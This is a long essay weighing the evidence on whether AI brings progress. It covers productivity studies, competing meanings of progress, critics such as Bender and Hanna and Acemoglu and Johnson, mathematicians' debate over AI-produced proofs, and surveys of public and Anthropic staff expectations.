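Some findings fit the critics' view better. According to Gibson, 38 percent of companies are over budget on AI and 85 percent plan to spend even more next year, although few are beating their savings goals. Spending more could be reasonable for a company that expects later gains. But in Gartner's survey of 297 heads of human resources, 78 percent said their leaders did not agree on where AI creates value, and a company whose leaders disagree about that can't easily explain what its extra spending is for. The first METR trial also fits the critics' view,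 because the programmers believed a tool was saving them time when it was slowing them down.

METR's second trial better fits the view that AI's value arrives late. The ten returning programmers appear to have gone from working more slowly with AI to working faster with it within about a year, though the estimates are imprecise and can't show whether the programmers had learned or the models had improved. Loran describes a scheduling program at a large airline that had proved valuable, yet flight controllers took 18 months to go from accepting half of its recommendations to accepting almost all of them. Loran worked on the project and gives no figures for the savings.

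Yotzov and colleagues plan to repeat their questions twice a year, which will allow a better test of whether the gains from AI are only delayed. When British executives first answered, between February and April 2025, they expected AI to raise their firms' productivity by an average of 1.5 percent over three years, or by spring 2028. By the winter of 2025 they had raised their forecast to 1.9 percent, although almost 90 percent still reported no effect. If the firms that adopted AI early have gained about as much as they expected by 2028, the gains were delayed. If they still report almost no gains and expect the same increase over the next three years, the critics will have a much stronger case.

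## What counts as progress, and who disputes it

If executives do report large gains from AI in 2028, people may still disagree about whether AI has brought progress, because they use the word in at least five senses. The table applies each sense to AI that reads hospital scans.

| Sense of progress | What it would mean for the scans | Why it may not follow from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| More capable systems | A new model finds more tumours in a standard test | |
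| Better output in ordinary use | A hospital's own reports contain fewer mistakes | The hospital's scanners may differ from those in the test |
| Higher productivity | The hospital gets more good reports for the same money | Doctors may spend as long checking reports as they used to spend writing them |
| Better lives | Patients live longer or suffer less | Some of the extra tumours would never have made anyone ill |
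| A fairer spread of gains | Patients who used to get the worst care gain at least as much as others | Perhaps only rich hospitals can afford the system |

People can agree from the same test results that a new model is better and still disagree about every other kind of progress. Those other kinds can also happen without any advance in AI. For example, a clinic could make care fairer by giving poor patients a cheap, two-year-old model.

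Averages can also hide who gains. Suppose AI raises the incomes of 10 people in a town of 100 by $19,000 a year each and lowers the incomes of the other 90 by $1,000. Average income rises by $1,000, so an economist could correctly report that the town is richer, even though nine out of ten residents would be right to complain that they are poorer.

### Progress toward what

The historian Leo Marx's 1987 essay *Does Improved Technology Mean Progress?* describes how Americans came to confuse better machines with a better society. Enlightenment thinkers such as Benjamin Franklin and Thomas Jefferson valued technology as a means to a freer and more just society. Jefferson doubted that factories would serve that end, so he wanted America's workshops to stay in Europe, even though shipping the goods across the Atlantic would cost more. By the 1840s, politicians were celebrating the railway as progress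 in itself. Marc Andreessen's manifesto, which equates growth with progress, belongs to this later tradition.

Leo Marx thought that better technology could bring progress, but only if people could answer the question "progress toward what?" That test is demanding, because people who disagree about the good society can still agree that they want electric light, and they wired their houses without first settling what electricity was for. The question is more useful for a particular purchase. A benefits office that wants shorter phone queues might choose a different chatbot from one that wants fewer wrong payments.

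The economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson are more concerned with who gains. In *Power and Progress* (2023), they attack the belief they call the productivity bandwagon, that wages rise whenever productivity does. They repeat an old joke about the factory of the future, with two employees, a man and a dog. The man feeds the dog, and the dog stops the man from touching the machines. Output per worker is enormous, but a second man would add nothing, so the owner has no reason to hire one. Employers compete for workers based on how much an extra worker would add to output, and a machine can lower that amount while raising average output per worker. Acemoglu and Johnson argue that workers may need bargaining power to get a share of the gains even when they become more valuable.

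Their best-known example is the British Industrial Revolution. According to figures that the economic historian Robert Allen compared in 2009, output per worker rose by 46 percent between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12 percent. Workers did much better later in the nineteenth century. Acemoglu and Johnson credit this partly to technologies such as railways, which created new kinds of work, and partly to unions and political reform.

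But population growth and war could also explain much of the early stagnation. England's population roughly doubled in those 60 years, and Britain spent about 20 of them at war with France. Both made food more expensive, so real wages might have fallen without the machines. This makes the period a poor guide to how long workers might wait for a share of the gains from AI. The handloom weavers are still evidence against the productivity bandwagon, because power looms ruined them whatever happened to the average wage.

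### The dispute over *The AI Con*

Acemoglu and Johnson accept that new machines are often productive. The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna concede much less in *The AI Con* (2025), arguing that "AI" is a label companies use to sell inferior substitutes for human work. According to Marc Schroeder's sympathetic review for the Canadian Association of University Teachers (CAUT), they think hospitals and universities with too little money and too much demand are especially easy to persuade to buy it. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog replied in *"The AI Con" Con* that Bender and Hanna describe AI systems as they were in 2020.

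Bender sets out the argument about the label more fully in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The computer scientist John McCarthy coined the term in a 1955 grant proposal to tie together several unrelated research problems and appeal to funders. People now apply it to programs that predict protein shapes, play chess, match faces or write text. The shared name suggests that one flexible machine does all this, but Bender considers the systems separate and "purpose-built". Bentham's Bulldog answers that hardly any word has a precise definition.

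Bender is right that the label "AI" can mislead buyers, because an AI weapons scanner and a language model have little in common. But "purpose-built" poorly describes today's leading language models, since the same model can translate a letter, write a program and look for a proof.

Bender and Hanna also call ChatGPT "souped-up autocomplete", because it produces text by predicting which words go together. Bentham's Bulldog replies that human neurons also learn by association and that the models acquire further abilities in later training. Neither description of how the models work can show how good their output is. A proof that passes a computer check is correct no matter how it was found, and a wrong answer about welfare benefits would be just as harmful if it came from a human.

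The results of late 2026 favour the reply. Bender and Hanna wrote that what companies are developing as AI "does not work". That claim is untenable now that language models help to prove famous theorems and the best ones, given a single try, beat a typical person at Google's test of easy questions. But the reply has also dated, because Bentham's Bulldog lists using a mouse and completing long tasks among the things AI cannot really do, and AI agents now do both.

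Bender and Hanna have a better argument about jobs than Bentham's Bulldog, who thinks they contradict themselves by calling AI's writing useless while warning that it will replace writers. An employer can save money with a machine that does a job worse than the person it replaces, as the theory of so-so automation explains. Commonwealth Bank tried to cut 45 jobs because of a voice bot when it still needed the staff. Bender and Hanna are wrong only if they assume that every replacement is inferior. In Jabarian and Henkel's experiment, AI interviewers found more people who took the job and stayed than human interviewers did.

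Bentham's Bulldog is also right to ask for comparisons. Someone who objects that an AI therapist sometimes gives bad advice should also count the good advice, and consider whether the patient would otherwise have a therapist at all. But Bentham's Bulldog doesn't always choose comparisons well. The reply plays down AI's energy use by estimating that 100 prompts amount to about 0.1 percent of a person's daily power use. That may reassure someone who types questions into a chatbot, but it doesn't apply to the Meta employees who left AI agents running for hours.

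Bender has not softened her position since the book came out. In *Six Problems With Talking About the "Ethical" or "Responsible" Use of "AI"* (August 2026), Bender and Muldowney reject the "untenable middle ground" of people who acknowledge AI's harms but defend careful use. They advise readers to judge each technology separately. Software that turns pictures of text into editable text is useful, for example, but in their view this doesn't justify using chatbots for research. They also complain that people defend AI by citing scientific results from other fields without knowing which technology produced them. This complaint is often fair, but it doesn't apply to the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, because the mathematician named the language model and explained what it contributed.

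Bender and Muldowney also ask how people who say they use AI carefully can know that they are not losing their skills. They have some support from METR's first trial, in which programmers misjudged how AI affected their speed.

Schroeder agrees with most of *The AI Con* but thinks Bender and Hanna expect too much from exposing hype. He writes in the CAUT review that governments are already committed to spreading AI and that only a stronger labour movement could change that. His argument would hold even if all the systems worked, because it is about who decides how they are used.

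### Mathematicians who accept that AI works

Mathematicians can check AI's output more strictly than almost anyone else. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (June 2026), which the International Mathematical Union endorsed, warned policymakers, "Don't believe the hype," and pointed out that technology companies have a commercial incentive to overstate what their products can do, according to The Next Web.

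Three months later, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao and colleagues, 2026). They accepted that language models "can solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics". *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion* (Howlett, 2026) reports that AI had solved one of the biggest a week earlier. Peter Scholze, one of the 25, had also endorsed the Leiden Declaration. The two positions are consistent, because a company's incentive to exaggerate is a reason to check its claims, some of which turn out to be true.

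That month, 42 mathematicians wrote to the president of the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, about the dangers of AI. Many people ask whether such warnings are just hype from AI companies. The mathematician Ben Green (2026) makes a similar point in *Open letter from Fellows of the Royal Society on AI existential risk*, answering that mathematicians can see how fast AI is developing without relying on the companies.

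The medallists nevertheless think that the race to solve famous problems is harming mathematics. In the past, a solution was a reliable sign that someone had found new ideas. Other mathematicians would then discuss and simplify the proof, sometimes until a student could learn it from a textbook. The medallists therefore call solving problems a "tool and proxy" for the real goal, understanding. If AI companies produce solutions faster than people can absorb them, mathematicians may get more answers but less understanding. The medallists also complain that companies rush to announce results without properly crediting earlier work.

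This resembles the problem with the quota of 200 queries a month, except that a correct proof is still worth having, unlike a pointless query.

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medallist who did not sign, gives an example in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter* (2026) of how someone can learn from a problem without solving it. At about 11 he tried to prove that the difference between two neighbouring cubes is never itself a cube, a small part of Fermat's Last Theorem. He wrote out differences between the cubes, and then differences between those differences:

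| | |
|---|---|
| Cubes | 1, 8, 27, 64, 125 |
| First differences | 7, 19, 37, 61 |
| Second differences | 12, 18, 24 |
| Third differences | 6, 6 |

He noticed that the numbers always end up constant. For cubes the constant is 3 × 2 × 1 = 6, for fourth powers it is 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24, and so on. This wasn't a proof, but it helped him understand polynomials much better when he studied them years later.

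Gowers still would not sign. He thinks some mathematicians solve problems in order to understand, while others seek understanding in order to solve problems. He did not want to tell the second group, in which he seems to include himself, that their attitude was wrong. He discloses that OpenAI gives him free and sometimes early access to its models but has never paid him.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, is much less sympathetic, and writes in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to "A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics"* (2026) that the medallists' objections "will not age well". He points out that mathematicians already rely on theorems they have not fully digested. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, fills thousands of pages, more than any one person can absorb. He also compares famous problems to finding a ship's longitude, which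 once took great ingenuity but can now be done with a GPS receiver.

Comparing an unreadable proof of the Riemann hypothesis to GPS works for an engineer who only needs to know that the theorem is true. GPS shows a sailor where the ship is, which is all the sailor needs to know. The proof would do much less for a mathematician who wants to know why the theorem is true.

M. Levent Doğan, a researcher at LMU Munich, agrees with the medallists about the value of understanding but also blames mathematicians. In the second response that Proofs and Prompts published, he writes that universities judge mathematicians by their publications, and that it is therefore strange to blame machines for becoming very good at producing what universities reward.

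The economist Joshua Gans makes a similar complaint about prizes in *The Mathematicians are struggling* (2026). Mathematicians chose seven problems in 2000, offered $1 million for each solution, and did not rule out computers. Gans adds that people had worked on these problems for decades, so the benefits of trying should already have arrived. This second argument is weak, because Fermat's Last Theorem was more than 350 years old when Andrew Wiles proved it in the 1990s, and his methods led to a great deal of new mathematics. Gans is more convincing when he points out that people can still attempt a problem after AI has solved it, although fewer will do so without the prize money and the glory.

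### What AI workers and the public expect

Anthropic's staff and the American public agree fairly well about what AI can do now, but their expectations differ widely. In *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Sacher, Cotter and colleagues asked both groups mostly the same questions. According to a Korean summary, *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), 10,980 American adults and 1,334 employees answered in August 2026.

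| | US public | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| Expect AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| Think that by 2030 AI could handle 80% or more of their own job | 5% of workers | More than half |
| Say AI cuts the time for a suitable task to a quarter or less | 26% of those who use it at work | 59% |

The staff know the technology well, but they have a stake in its success. Many of them write code, so their experience may be a good guide to programming but not to nursing. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. So people who expected AI to be more capable were not necessarily optimistic about its effect on people's lives.

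Sacher and colleagues also put each person's answers into a model of the economy. The median forecast for American economic growth in 2030 was 17.1 percent for staff and 5.4 percent for the public, according to the Korean summary. Growth is usually 2 or 3 percent a year, so even the public's answers imply a boom. Probably few of the people surveyed meant to predict one, which is a reason to treat both figures cautiously.

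Surveys by the Pew Research Center, a polling organisation, show that Americans have become more worried about AI in daily life. In June 2026, 52 percent were more concerned than excited about its growing use and only 9 percent were more excited than concerned, according to *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (Park, 2026). Almost all of the increase came between 2022 and 2023, when the share who were more concerned rose from 38 to 52 percent. That share has barely changed since, although AI has improved a great deal. If people were worried mainly because AI worked badly, one would expect their concern to have fallen.

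Many people who use AI also expect it to do harm. TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026) reports that 49 percent of American adults use chatbots, up from 33 percent two years earlier. McClain's *How opinions and use of AI differ by age* (2026) reports that young adults are the age group most likely to think AI will be bad for society and for themselves. A job applicant may use AI because all the other applicants do, and still wish that nobody had it. Widespread use is therefore poor evidence that people think AI is good for them overall.

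Another poll covered purpose and relationships, which productivity figures leave out. In May 2026, 69 percent of American adults said AI would weaken the bonds between people, according to *Human Purpose in Peril* (Rainie and Anderson, 2026). Asked to choose between two statements, 64 percent said AI would undermine people's sense of purpose by replacing them in most tasks, and 36 percent said it would help people find greater purpose by freeing them from routine tasks. These shares total 100 percent, so people who expected little change seem to have had no suitable answer. Most respondents also described their own use of AI positively, saying, for example, that it had helped them learn something.

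People's opinions also depend on the task. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew survey of 3,488 adults. Respondents were most open to AI translating for patients and least open to it deciding on insurance claims. Sixty percent were uncomfortable with AI in tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and 30 percent were comfortable. They were split on whether AI would improve patients' health, but about half thought it would damage the relationship between patients and doctors. A hospital could show that its AI diagnoses patients more accurately and still not satisfy people who want a doctor to make the final decision.

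### The missing quadrant

Someone can expect AI to become very powerful without expecting it to improve people's lives quickly. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) defend this position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*. They sort opinions by whether a person takes seriously AI's potential to transform society, and whether that person takes seriously the obstacles between a capable system and its benefits.

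Many heads of AI companies expect AI to keep improving quickly and think superintelligence will remove the obstacles to its effects. People who want to protect existing professions and institutions tend to doubt the rapid improvement but expect the obstacles to remain. Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but think its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations can change. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor had already compared AI to electricity and the internet, using "normal" without implying that AI was unimportant.

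Their example is a hypothetical drug that takes three years to discover and seven to test. If AI makes discovery ten times as fast and testing stays the same, the total falls from 10 years to 7.3. Halving the testing time without AI would reduce it to 6.5 years, and doing both would reduce it to 3.8. People who defend existing institutions are right that better AI alone would achieve fairly little here. But Kapoor and colleagues think researchers should go on to ask whether safe testing could take less time, perhaps with more computer simulation.

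They also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and its performance on open-ended ones. When they had AI agents attempt open-ended AI research, expert reviewers firmly rejected the resulting papers. This would help explain why AI can prove famous theorems but still disappoint an executive who wants a new strategy. The gap may not last, so they plan to repeat the tests with newer models.

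Kapoor and colleagues published the essay to announce a research organisation, STABL, so they have a reason to describe their position as neglected, though they acknowledge that others share it. Deciding which obstacles to remove is harder. They cite resistance to self-driving cars, which they consider safer than human drivers, as a case where protecting the status quo holds back progress. Clinical trials are slow too, but they were needed to show that a machine for chest compressions was no better than a paramedic's hands. Faster testing would not determine who benefits, because a drug that reaches the market in 3.8 years can still cost more than most patients can afford.
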